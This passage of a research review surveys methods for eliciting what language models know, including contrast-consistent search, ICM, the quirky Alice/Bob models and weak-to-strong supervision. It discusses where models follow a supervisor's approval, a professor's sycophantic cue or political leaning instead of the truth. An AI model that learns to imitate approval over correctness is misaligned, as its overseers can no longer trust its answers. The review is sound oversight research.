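Earlier experiments support part of this objection. Hermann and Lampinen's networks preferred an easy feature to a more reliable one, so ease can outweigh reliability. This helps the supervisor only if the intended concept is the easier one. Wrong labels also push the model towards approval for as long as its outputs differ from them, and longer training gives them more time to do so.

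Fine-tuning can also produce a model that relies on more than one concept. Kirichenko and colleagues' classifier used both the bird and the background, and a model could likewise combine correctness with approval. It might look entirely correct on short solutions but follow approval on the long ones where the two conflict.

Experiments can test this premise well on tasks with known answers. Researchers can vary the number of wrong labels and the length of training, then measure how often the student repeats its supervisor's mistakes.

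### Concepts with disputed edges

A model could learn the right concept from the labelled cases and still apply it to new ones in a way people would reject. How much this matters depends on the concept. For arithmetical correctness, the rules of arithmetic settle every case, including sums nobody has done. A model might do badly on long sums, but researchers can check its answers with a computer.

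Harm and helpfulness are different, because people's judgements partly determine what these words cover, and people have not judged every case. One commenter on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* gave the example of land ownership. American law traditionally held that a landowner also controlled the space above the land, without limit. After aeroplanes were invented, the law changed so that landowners could not forbid flights over their land. A model trained on every earlier property dispute could have learned either version of ownership, since both gave the same answers in those disputes. A model that let landowners forbid flights would have applied the old law correctly, but it would not have done what people wanted once they had considered the new case.

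Another commenter thought "trees" was more likely than "justice" to be a natural concept. Whether something is a tree depends mostly on facts about trees, while whether something is just may also depend on human social instincts, which have a long and partly accidental evolutionary history. A model could know a great deal about the world and still not arrive at the human concept of justice from that knowledge alone.

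The reply in the same discussion was that natural abstractions are discrete, meaning that no two are arbitrarily close together. People can learn what "snow" means from a few examples because there are few nearby concepts to confuse it with. If harm were discrete, labels would only have to come close enough to identify it. Discreteness is plausible for snow, but it doesn't solve the problem of land ownership, because the two versions there are clearly distinct and still no number of disputes about fences could have separated them.

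ARC's answer is to ask only questions that have clear answers. In its example, someone replaces a chair piece by piece within a minute. People may disagree about whether it is still the same chair, but it would plainly be false to say that it looks the same because nothing has happened to it. Similarly, people may disagree about which arrangements of atoms count as a strawberry, but not about whether a given one grew on an ordinary plant. ARC thinks such questions may be enough to keep people safe, since it would be a sign of trouble if it were unclear whether people were alive and healthy. People could then leave harder questions about what they want to their later, wiser selves.

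This narrows what the model has to get right, which makes the premise easier to satisfy, but it leaves out some of the cases that people worry about most. ARC gives the example of a ten-second advertisement, chosen so skilfully that the viewer decides five years later to devote their life to making paperclips. Every clear question about the viewer's health and safety would get a reassuring and true answer. Whether the advertisement harmed the viewer is a borderline question about what counts as harm, and ARC does not expect this kind of elicitation to answer it.

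Experiments can test only part of this premise. For arithmetic, researchers can train a model on short sums and test it on long ones. For harm, they can withhold cases on which people already agree and check whether the model extends the concept to them. Where people disagree, or have never considered the case, there is no agreed answer to check the model against. Researchers could ask people to judge the case after long reflection, but this would measure the model's agreement with the results of that procedure, and people might dispute whether the procedure was the right one.

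## Tests of whether truth stands out among rival features

Some methods try to extract true answers from a pretrained model without labels. With nothing to indicate which concept people want, these methods can only find one that already stands out in the model, so their successes and failures are evidence about whether truth is more salient than rival features.

### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS). It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Starting from a set of yes-no questions without answers, it has five steps:

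1. Write each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", as in "Are cats mammals? Yes". Exactly one text in each pair is true.
2. Run both texts through the frozen model and record the activations.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and likewise for "No". Otherwise the most obvious difference within a pair would be its last word.
4. Fit a linear probe that turns each activation into a probability of being true, p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text, by minimising the loss below.
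5. Use the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ as the probability that the answer is yes.

The loss for each question is:

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add to 1. A probe could satisfy it by always giving 0.5, so the second term pushes at least one of the two probabilities towards 0. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The loss doesn't determine which of the probe's two groups of answers means "yes". Burns and colleagues tried both readings and reported the more accurate one, so in practice the method needs a little outside information.

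Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for prompting and 83.7% for a probe trained on true labels. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This had a large effect on only one model, whose accuracy when prompted fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 82%. They warn that the prefix may have lowered accuracy just because it was unusual, since a prefix of correctly answered questions had a similar effect.

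*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* concludes that truth is a salient feature, for two reasons. Its method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), sometimes worked well with a single unlabelled pair, although this varied between datasets. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the data vary most, could also replace the CCS loss. It reached 70.1% accuracy when applied to the differences between paired activations.

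The PCA result measures truth's prominence directly, but only within the pairs. The two texts in a pair differ only in the last word, and step 3 removes most of that word's effect, so truth has far fewer rival features in what remains than it would have in the full activations.

### Other features are consistent too

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2023) proves that the loss used in contrast-consistent search does not single out truth. For any property that a question either has or lacks, such as containing the letter z, a probe can assign probability p⁺ = 1 to the answer "yes" and p⁻ = 0 to "no" if the question has the property, and the reverse if it doesn't. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero. There are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to answer 100 yes-no questions, and each corresponds to a probe with zero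 loss.

A second theorem covers imperfect probes. If a probe gives 0.9 and 0.2 for a question, replacing these with 0.1 and 0.8 reverses the answer. In both pairs, the sum differs from 1 by 0.1 and the most extreme probability is 0.1 from certainty. One can therefore reverse the answers to any chosen questions without changing a corrected version of the loss that treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike.

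For the mathematical solutions, a probe for confident wording, or for what the supervisor would approve, could therefore satisfy the loss just as well as a probe for correctness. The theorems don't show that CCS will find such a probe, because CCS uses linear probes, which can't express every function, and training may favour some of the functions they can express. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what CCS finds in practice.

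The experiments used film reviews and Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. In the first, each prompt ended with "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. CCS, PCA and a clustering method had classified the sentiment of the original reviews well, but their accuracy fell to chance on the altered prompts. PCA and clustering separated the prompts by their last word instead. So did many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights.

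In the second experiment, the prompt described Alice, an expert on film reviews, and gave her opinion of each review, again chosen at random. The methods now predicted Alice's opinion. This resembles ARC's reporter that predicts a human's answer, but Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may have detected only whether the last word of the prompt matched the word attributed to Alice.

That explanation doesn't work for the third experiment, in which Alice had not yet given an answer to match. The task was to name the topic of a text, and the prompt explained that Alice disliked capitalism and always answered wrongly when the topic was a company. Almost half the CCS probes gave the wrong answers Alice would give about companies but did well on other topics. PCA and clustering mostly gave the correct topic.

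Farquhar and colleagues measured prominence as well as accuracy by plotting the directions in which the activations varied most. After they added the random words to the reviews, the activations grouped most clearly by word ("banana" or "shed") and more weakly by sentiment. The model still represented sentiment, but less prominently than the added word.

When the task was to choose the topic of a text, however, the correct choice was more prominent than the words "banana" and "shed" in Chinchilla, and PCA and clustering found it. With a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, Alice had to repeat an opinion several times before the methods picked it up instead of the correct answer, while one mention was enough with Chinchilla and the ordinary T5.

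CCS and PCA also agreed with each other more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would. PCA ignores the consistency condition, so the condition probably contributes little. According to *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), CCS rests on the assumption that once it has removed the most salient difference within the pairs, the next most salient one will be knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues' experiments show that the next one can be a different feature.

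Farquhar and colleagues expect that adding more consistency conditions would rule out trivial features such as banana and shed, but not the beliefs of other people, which can be just as consistent as the truth. They also doubt an earlier suggestion that a model contains few features as consistent as the truth, so that researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Their reason is that a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people.

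### Models trained to answer wrongly for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, found more encouraging evidence with probes that use some labels. They fine-tuned eight pretrained models on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained Bob. In the addition dataset, for example, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, so the model should say that 21 + 34 = 65 is false for Alice and true for Bob.

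They then trained linear probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's examples and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. Both the truth and the model's upcoming output match all of Alice's labels, but they differ in Bob's examples, so the test shows which one the probe learned.

The probes' predictions mostly matched the truth in the middle layers, but in later layers they sometimes matched the model's output instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer at which a probe scored close to its best on examples like those it was trained on.

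They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true example above a randomly chosen false one. A probe trained on Bob's answers scored 0.53 on Bob's hard questions, hardly better than guessing. A probe trained on true labels for Alice's hard questions reached 0.87. The best probe trained only on Alice's easy questions scored 0.79 on Bob's hard ones, a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 75%.

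This test directly compares two concepts that fit the labels equally well, and a linear probe usually picked up truth. But the result applies only to probes on frozen activations, and fine-tuning the whole model might favour a different concept. Mallen and colleagues had also fine-tuned each model on correct answers for Alice, which may have made truth easier to read from the activations than it was after pretraining.

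The same experiments support Farquhar and colleagues' doubts about methods that use no labels. CCS and the PCA method both ignore labels, yet they did better when Mallen and colleagues fitted them only to Alice's easy, trustworthy examples. Fitting them to all the examples instead lowered the PGR from 54% to 15% for CCS and from 54% to 36% for the PCA method.

The wording of the prompts mattered too. In Mistral 7B, replacing a single question format with a mixture of formats reduced the PGR of CCS from 67% to about zero, while the best probe trained with labels fell only from 87% to 83%. When every format ended with the same question about whether the statement was correct, CCS recovered to 52%. Differences in format may have been more prominent than truth until the shared ending made the examples more alike.

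CCS and PCA had one advantage over labelled probes. If they scored well on Alice's easy examples, they nearly always scored well on Bob's hard ones, whereas a labelled probe that scored well on Alice's examples could still follow the model's output on Bob's.

### Labels that predict one another

A newer method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), looks for salient concepts in a model's predictions instead of its activations. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use a pretrained model to label a whole dataset so that each label is easy to predict from all the others. The score for a set of labels is:

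U = α × Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

P is the probability that the model gives to label yᵢ for input xᵢ when its prompt contains the other examples with their labels. The constant α sets the weight given to this predictability. Two different answers to the same problem, for example, contradict each other if both are labelled true. Without the second term, the search could reach a high score by giving every example the same label.

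Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the search starts with about eight random labels. It then picks an example, gives it the label with the highest probability under the model, and repairs any contradictions. The new label stays if the score rises, and it may stay even if the score falls, though this becomes less likely as the search goes on. The search can also return to earlier examples and correct their labels. Afterwards, Wen and colleagues fine-tune the model on the labels or include them in its prompt.

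The table shows the resulting accuracy on four tasks, with CCS for comparison where Wen and colleagues tested it.

| Task | Labels from people or answer keys | ICM | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a solution to a school mathematics problem correct? | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Is an answer true or a common misconception? | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Which of two replies is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
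| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5% | 79.7% | not tested |

On the last task, human annotators scored only 60%, so the method drew out an ability that training on their labels could not have reliably produced. Wen and colleagues also used the method to train a reward model, which scores replies during reinforcement learning, for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant did about as well as one trained with Anthropic's human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code.

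The method's labels also worked better in prompts than equally accurate labels with random mistakes. Wen and colleagues suspect this is because the mistakes in the method's labels fit the model's understanding of the task.

However, the score does not measure truth. If a model can predict labels based on tone as confidently as labels based on correctness, the two sets of labels can score equally well. Researchers could compute U for each set to compare how salient the two concepts are. The intended concept was probably more salient than its rivals on these tasks, but this is only an inference from the results in the table, which show that the labels were accurate.

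Wen and colleagues also designed a task on which the method should fail. They had a model write pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and defined that one as better. They asked Meta's Llama 3.1 70B only to judge which poem was better. The method did no better than guessing. They describe the preference as not salient, because the model's concept of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun.

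The method failed because neither the question nor any label pointed to the sun. This shows that the method can't identify an arbitrary preference without such a clue, but it doesn't settle whether the preference is salient by the working definition, because the experiment didn't measure how easily the model could learn it. A rule about one word might take very few labelled examples to learn.

### How much the successes depend on the tasks

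Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* that much simpler methods come close to the same results. On the mathematics and helpfulness tasks, fine-tuning the model on its own answers, after removing contradictions, nearly matched fine-tuning on a small set of correct labels. On the helpfulness task, even one example with a random label in the prompt brought accuracy within one percentage point of prompts with correct labels.

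The misconceptions task may also have leaked some of the answers. For some questions, all the suggested answers had the same correct label, and the method's consistency rule used this fact. If the model correctly labelled one answer as false, the rule labelled the others as false too.

Shrivastava and colleagues had trouble reproducing ICM itself. In their run on the helpfulness task, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. A developer without true labels could not have known when to stop the run.

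They conclude that these datasets make elicitation easy, because no common feature in them is more salient than the truth. They see no strong reason to expect the simple methods to work where people hold a consistent and salient false belief.

### Adding rival features to mathematics problems

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built such harder tests in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They used Llama 3.1 8B with no training beyond pretraining. Each prompt contained a school mathematics problem, a correct and an incorrect solution, and the claim that the solution shown first was more correct than the other. The model had to judge the claim without writing out its reasoning.

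They then added one of three rival features to a solution chosen at random, so that the feature gave no information about which solution was correct:

| Rival feature | What changed in the prompt | Loss of accuracy for most methods |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | A sentence reported that a professor had given the same answer as the chosen solution | more than 10 percentage points |
| Punctuation | The chosen solution had extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops | within 5 points |
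| Tense | The chosen solution was in the past or future tense | within 2 points |

The methods included CCS, PCA and bootstrapping, which puts the model's own earlier answers into its prompt as solved examples. Canavan and colleagues also trained an easy-to-hard probe on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applied it to the mathematics problems. Using labels on easy examples did not remove the problem.

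Canavan and colleagues suggest that sycophancy caused the largest losses because it is the most salient of the three features. They infer its salience from those losses, so the explanation is circular without a separate measurement of salience. The professor's answer also differs from the other two features because, unlike an exclamation mark, it is a reason to believe one of the solutions, at least for a model that can't solve the problem.

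An independent test would first measure how easily the model learns each feature, for example by counting the labelled examples it needs, and then check whether the most easily learned feature does the most damage. Lovering and colleagues likewise measured extractability before testing which feature fine-tuning favoured.

### Political leaning and toxicity

Canavan and colleagues also used two datasets in which the rival features occurred naturally. The first contained political statements with uncorrelated labels for factual correctness and political leaning. With a prompt about whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched political leaning better than correctness. With a prompt about whether the statement was factually correct, nearly every method's answers still matched political leaning better. The only exceptions were methods that combined many PCA directions.

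The second dataset contained comments from news sites. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, almost every method gave answers that matched toxicity about as well as they matched explicitness, or better. Only bootstrapping was clearly better at following the question.

These results are more worrying than the ones with added punctuation, because the rival feature was already in the data and the prompt named the intended concept. But they don't isolate the effect of salience. A model with 8 billion parameters may often be able to identify which side would make a political claim without having the knowledge to judge whether the claim is true. In that case, making truth more salient would not help.

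Rival features also appeared in a dataset of computer command sequences, some of them malicious. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a summary of the same work, Canavan and colleagues attribute poor results on this dataset partly to features such as the length of the answer. Results often worsened when most or all of the training sequences were safe, as they would be in a search for rare misbehaviour. When at least 99% were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe, which doesn't train on those sequences, exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. It reached 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter model.

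Another test mixed mathematics problems with political opinions that have no correct answer. The methods should have been confident about the mathematics and uncertain about the politics. Some of them separated mathematics from politics instead of truth from falsehood. Bootstrapping labelled all the politically liberal answers as correct.

### Combining many probes with a few easy labels

If the most salient concept is the wrong one, the intended concept may still be among the next few. Canavan and colleagues tested this by combining the scores of 128 or 256 probes, using either random or leading PCA directions. In one version, each probe counted positively if it agreed with the combined answer so far on more than half of the examples, and negatively otherwise. This prevents the probes from cancelling one another out, but the majority could still follow a rival feature.

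In the other version, easy labelled examples determined how much each probe counted:

weight ∝ exp[(AUROC on the easy examples − 0.5) / 0.1]

A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on the easy examples counts about 20 times as much as one with 0.6. Canavan and colleagues also trained single probes jointly on the CCS loss for the hard examples and the correct labels for the easy ones. The unlabelled hard examples would supply concepts that matter for the hard task, and the easy labels would rule out concepts unrelated to truth.

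Both ideas helped in some cases but not reliably. Combinations of PCA directions followed factual correctness instead of political leaning, but they did not solve the problem with toxicity. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* proposes grouping similar pairs and centring each group separately. This normalisation made no appreciable difference to CCS or PCA when the prompt contained a professor's answer.

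If the supervisor of the mathematical solutions tried the same combination, the labels on the short solutions could help distinguish truth from tone but, as before, not from the supervisor's own approval.

Canavan and colleagues tested only prompts and probes, so their results don't show what a model would learn from fine-tuning on weak labels. They also warn that the failures could go unnoticed. They needed the correct answers to see that a method had followed the professor or the political leaning, and developers would not have those answers for the tasks where they most need such a method.

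## What strong students learn from weak labels

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI ran the founding experiment on learning from weak labels. They used models from the GPT-4 family that had only been pretrained. The largest took about ten million times as much compute to pretrain as the smallest.

The language tasks were yes-or-no questions made from 22 standard datasets, on subjects such as ethics and sentiment. In the chess task, a model had to find the best move in a position. In the reward modelling task, it had to predict which of two chatbot replies a human labeller had preferred.

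| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | more than 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | PGR rises |
| Chess puzzles | near 0 with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 40% when the two models are close in size | PGR falls |
| Reward modelling | usually about 10%, almost never above 20% | little benefit |

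Students outperformed their supervisors in almost every combination of sizes. However, PGR compares a student only with its supervisor and the ceiling, so it doesn't show whether fine-tuning on weak labels improved the model. In chess, some students with much weaker supervisors did worse than the same model without fine-tuning.

Burns and colleagues could not explain why the language tasks went so much better than reward modelling. Low salience may be part of the reason, since further training on the conversation text, without the preferences, improved the results. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) notes that weak supervision still typically closes only part of the gap to training on true labels, and *Trust Functions* (2026) proposes learning which weak labels to trust instead of treating them all alike.

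### Learning the supervisor's mistakes

When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy in reward modelling often rose and then fell, well before it had trained on every example once. Each example was still new, so the student was learning something the supervisor's mistakes had in common, not memorizing individual examples.

Stopping training at the best point would have raised the PGR by about 5 percentage points in reward modelling and 15 on the language tasks, but finding that point requires true labels. On the language tasks, stopping when the student best matched held-out weak labels gained only about a third as much.

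Burns and colleagues also measured how often students agreed with their supervisors. If a supervisor is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions, a student that is always right agrees with it on 70% of them. The actual students often agreed with their supervisors noticeably more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some of the mistakes.

Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had the same labels and more capacity to fit them. This is good evidence that a student's prior biases affect what it learns. A large pretrained model seems to have trouble learning the mistakes of a small one, at least from limited fine-tuning data.

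### Rewarding the student for its own verdicts

If the intended concept is already salient, it may help to let the student overrule its supervisor. Burns and colleagues did this by adding a confidence term to the usual loss:

L = (1 − α) × CE(f, w) + α × CE(f, v)

CE is the cross-entropy, f is the student's probability that the answer is yes, and w is the supervisor's. The student's own answer, v, is f rounded to 0 or 1, with the threshold set so that half the examples in each batch count as yes. Minimising this loss is equivalent to training the student towards the mixture (1 − α)w + αv.

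Suppose the supervisor gives a solution a 0.2 probability of being correct and the student gives it 0.7, which rounds to 1. When α is 0, the target is 0.2, so training lowers the student's probability towards the supervisor's. When α is 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.8, so training makes the student more confident in its own prediction.

For the largest students, α rose steadily from 0 to 0.75 over the first fifth of training, passing 0.5 after about 13% of training. From then on, the target for each example always favored the student's current prediction, even when the weak label differed. The weak labels therefore had most of their influence at the start, when the easiest concepts to learn had an advantage.

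The confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. It worked mainly by making students copy fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. In a few cases, the student's answers were correct more often than they matched its training labels.

The same mechanism could backfire if the most salient concept is a rival to the intended one. For example, a student might start out judging mathematical solutions by tone. When the supervisor correctly rejects a confidently worded solution, the label contradicts the student's verdict. The loss discounts that label as it would a mistaken one, because it can't distinguish a student that knows better than its supervisor from one that is wrong. The student then becomes more confident in judging by tone.

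The loss also did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning for smaller students, and it helped little or made results worse when the two models were close in size. The rule that half the verdicts must be yes suits balanced datasets like these. A supervisor looking for a rare kind of harm would need a different threshold, which Burns and colleagues suggest estimating from the weak labels.

EleutherAI tested these ideas on open models, using Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B. The PGR was positive on all 21 datasets that could show a difference. The confidence loss beat the ordinary loss on 16 of them, but an advantage that large would arise about one time in seven even if the confidence loss had no average benefit. This is consistent with the earlier result, because Burns and colleagues also found little effect at roughly these model sizes.

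EleutherAI's other attempts to rely more on the student's prior preferences did no better. In one, the student relabelled its own training data and a fresh copy learned from the new labels. Two rounds of this gave no consistent improvement. EleutherAI warns that many rounds might lead the student to whatever function is most salient to it, whether or not it is related to the task.

### How many labels it takes to learn imitation

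In the earlier description-length calculation, imitation eventually gave the shorter message because it predicts the supervisor's mistakes. The result depends heavily on how easy imitation is for the student, as another set of invented numbers illustrates. If a supervisor is right 80% of the time, encoding its labels takes 0.722 bits per label with the intended rule and none with exact imitation, but exact imitation takes more bits to state.

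| Extra bits needed to state the imitation rule | Labels until imitation wins, supervisor right 80% of the time | Labels until imitation wins, supervisor right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 6,926 | 17,458 |
| 500 | 693 | 1,746 |
| 20 | 28 | 70 |

If pretraining has cut the extra bits needed to specify imitation from 5,000 to 500, imitation becomes the better rule after a tenth as many labels. This is only a rough guide to the experiments, because a network can learn part of a supervisor's behaviour, and the weak labels in the language tasks were probabilities, which reveal more about the supervisor than a yes or no does.

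Experiments support the idea that the outcome depends on how easy the mistakes are to predict. Burns and colleagues made several sets of labels with the same accuracy but different mistakes. When the mistakes followed a very simple rule, falling only on the longest texts, students learned them much faster than they learned the mistakes of a real weak model. When the mistakes were random, students often kept improving throughout training.

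They then made imitation as easy as possible by adding a sentence to each prompt that gave the supervisor's label. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary fine-tuning, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. The student's capability and the accuracy of the labels had not changed. The confidence loss had seemed to solve most of the problem, but it helped little when the student could copy the label from the prompt.

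This supports Burns and colleagues' warning that people may be easy for future models to imitate, a problem they call imitation saliency. Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, but that trend might reverse when the supervisor is a person.

They also warn about pretraining leakage, since the pretraining text may have contained similar questions and their answers. This would give the intended rule an unusually short description for the student. If leakage accounted for 2,000 of the 5,000 bits in the example, without it imitation would win after about 4,156 labels instead of 6,926.

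Burns and colleagues tested the effect of leakage with DINO image models, which had learned from pictures without category labels. They trained linear classifiers on DINO's frozen activations, using labels from AlexNet, an older network that classified 56.6% of the pictures correctly. One student reached 60.7%, with a ceiling of 63.7%, and a larger one reached 64.2%, with a ceiling of 74.9%. Their PGRs were about 58% and 42%, so students can outperform their supervisors even when pretraining didn't include the answers. The experiment doesn't address imitation saliency, because pretraining was no more likely to make DINO represent AlexNet's mistakes than to make GPT-4 represent those of a smaller model.

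### Which mistakes pass to the student

A supervisor's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to what a student will learn from it. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, make this precise for students that are linear in the labels, such as a linear regression on frozen activations. In the simplest case, they split the supervisor's average squared error into a part that the student can represent and a part that it can't:

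supervisor's error = inherited part + filtered part

student's error = inherited part + A

A is the error the student would have even with true labels. The student beats its supervisor if the filtered part is larger than A. In one of Li and Cai's examples, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two cases, but the student's error is 3 in the first and 6 in the second. These numbers fit if A is 2 and the supervisors' error splits into 1 inherited and 4 filtered in the first case, and 4 inherited and 1 filtered in the second.

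This fits another of Burns and colleagues' tests, in which the supervisor was a linear probe that used only some of the activations available to the student. The student could represent everything the supervisor had learned, and it barely outperformed the supervisor. When the researchers added random mistakes to the supervisor's labels, the student corrected most of them but kept the systematic ones.

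Li and Cai also prove that unlabelled data alone, however much there is, cannot determine how much of a supervisor's error a student will inherit. They describe two situations that have the same inputs, supervisors and students, and differ only in the unknown truth. A student trained on the first supervisor's labels does better than that supervisor in one situation and worse in the other. Telling the two situations apart requires some true labels. The number required depends on how many differences between the supervisors remain unresolved, not on the size of the student's representation. The proofs don't cover fine-tuning a whole network, which changes the features.

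### Labels spread to neighbouring inputs

Lang and colleagues' theory covers the correction of wrong labels as well as coverage expansion. Both depend on the student giving neighbouring inputs the same answer.

For correcting labels, let α be the share of labels in a class that are wrong. Suppose that any sufficiently large group of correctly labelled inputs on which the student is right has neighbours among the wrongly labelled ones. If the group makes up a share u of the correctly labelled inputs, its neighbours must make up more than c × u of the wrongly labelled ones. For a student that always gives neighbours the same answer, and does not disagree with the labels too often, the theorem then says:

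true error ≤ disagreement with the weak labels + α(1 − 1.5c)

If 20% of the labels are wrong, c = 0.8, and the student disagrees with 18% of the labels, then the student's error is at most 18% − 4% = 14%, lower than the supervisor's 20%. The student can't fit every wrong label, because it would have to treat those inputs differently from their correctly labelled neighbours.

In the film reviews, the crude rule based on "incredible" and "horrible" mislabelled 11% of the negative reviews it covered, and the student was wrong on at most 4% of them. For positive reviews, the rule was wrong 33% of the time, and the student's worst result was 35%. Lang and colleagues had estimated a c of 0.85 for the negative reviews and 0.50 for the positive ones, and a tighter version of the theorem limited the student's error rate to 5% and 37%. The theory distinguished the class where the student corrected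 the rule's errors from the one where it didn't, though this is a single dataset.

All of this can hold even if the neighbours aren't alike in the way people intend. Suppose that every short solution the supervisor accepts is sound and confidently worded, and every one they reject is wrong and hedged. The student then has to classify 100 long proofs.

| Long proofs | Number | Verdict if neighbours share soundness | Verdict if neighbours share tone |
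|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and confident | 30 | accept | accept |
| Sound but hedged | 30 | accept | reject |
| Flawed but confident | 30 | reject | accept |
| Flawed and hedged | 10 | reject | reject |

The student labels all 100 solutions correctly if its activations group them by soundness, but only 40 if they group them by tone, which is worse than guessing.

The theorem's conditions don't hold in the second case, so the result doesn't contradict it. The 30 sound but hedged proofs are half of all the sound ones, and none of them has a neighbour among the accepted short solutions, so c is 0 for that group. But the supervisor couldn't discover this by measuring c, because expansion is defined within each true class, and Lang and colleagues used the true labels of the reviews to estimate it.

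Training on easy cases may not improve performance on hard ones, even when the labels are perfect. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on correct solutions to chess puzzles below a certain difficulty. The models improved on the average puzzle, but on the hardest ones they did about as well as before fine-tuning, or slightly worse. On the study's language tasks, large models trained only on easy examples often did well. The gap in difficulty between easy and hard examples may explain some of this difference, as may the content of the tasks.

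A rival concept can also cause problems when the supervisor labels everything. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, analyse data with a minority group that breaks a misleading pattern, like the water birds on land in the earlier experiments. In their theory, if this group is equally common in the supervisor's training data and the student's, the student will outperform its supervisor, given enough weak labels. The gain shrinks with the square of the difference between the group's shares of the two datasets, and the student may end up worse than its supervisor. To remedy this, they retrain the student on the examples it is most confident about. Like the confidence loss, this relies on the student being confident for the right reasons.

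### What pretraining contributes

These theories mostly take the student's representation as given. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead ask how pretraining lets a student outperform its supervisor. In their mathematical model, the intended concept is a single direction in a very high-dimensional space. The inputs follow a bell curve in every direction but vary more along one, and they model pretraining as finding that direction with PCA.

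They choose a kind of concept that is very hard to learn from scratch. In so many dimensions, a random starting direction is almost perpendicular to the right one, and training can't find its way even with true labels. If pretraining has found a direction close enough to the intended one, each training step tends to bring the student closer still. After T steps, the limit on its expected squared distance from the intended direction is roughly

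r^T × D₀ + (1 − r^T) × D∞

where r is slightly less than 1. D₀ depends on how close the student has to be at the start. D∞ is smaller and depends on the size of the training steps and on the square of the supervisor's bias. The student therefore improves at first and then levels off at a limit that the supervisor's mistakes partly determine. In simulations with long training, its error eventually crept back up towards the supervisor's.

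The proof explains why a salient concept helps, but it assumes that the most prominent direction in the pretraining data is close to the intended concept. For three example functions, the guaranteed region extends only 0.6 to 6.1 degrees around that concept, although in simulations the region reached about 50 degrees. If the most prominent direction were tone, and tone were nearly perpendicular to correctness, the guarantee would not apply.

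Yao and colleagues also tested real language models, using 154 pretraining checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. The weak labels came from models with about a billion parameters, which judged which replies were more helpful or harmless. Students from roughly the first 15 Pythia checkpoints did not outperform their supervisor. Students from later checkpoints did, and their accuracy then levelled off and fluctuated.

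Accuracy after weak supervision rose and fell with the accuracy of a linear probe on the same checkpoint. In Pythia, probe accuracy accounted for about 90% of the variation in student accuracy on the harmlessness task. This is partly expected because each student was itself a linear classifier on the frozen model, so the two measurements differ mainly in their labels. Yao and colleagues attribute the late fluctuations to noise in the weak labels. Sudden switches between shallow and general rules, which Wen and colleagues found late in the pretraining of other models, may also have contributed.

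In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) allow the student's features to change during fine-tuning. The student is a two-layer network. For each task, pretraining has identified a small subspace that contains the right direction, but not the direction itself. The student generates inputs that lie mostly in the target task's subspace, and the weak model scores them.

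They prove that many of the student's units then align with the right direction, and that the number of examples needed depends on the size of the subspace rather than the size of the whole input. In a simulation with 1,024 input dimensions and a subspace of 128, suitable units reached a similarity of about 0.95 to the right direction, where 1 is a perfect match. Units for another task kept their own direction. Ordinary fine-tuning on true scores, with inputs from the whole space, pulled those other units towards the target task before the student had learned it.

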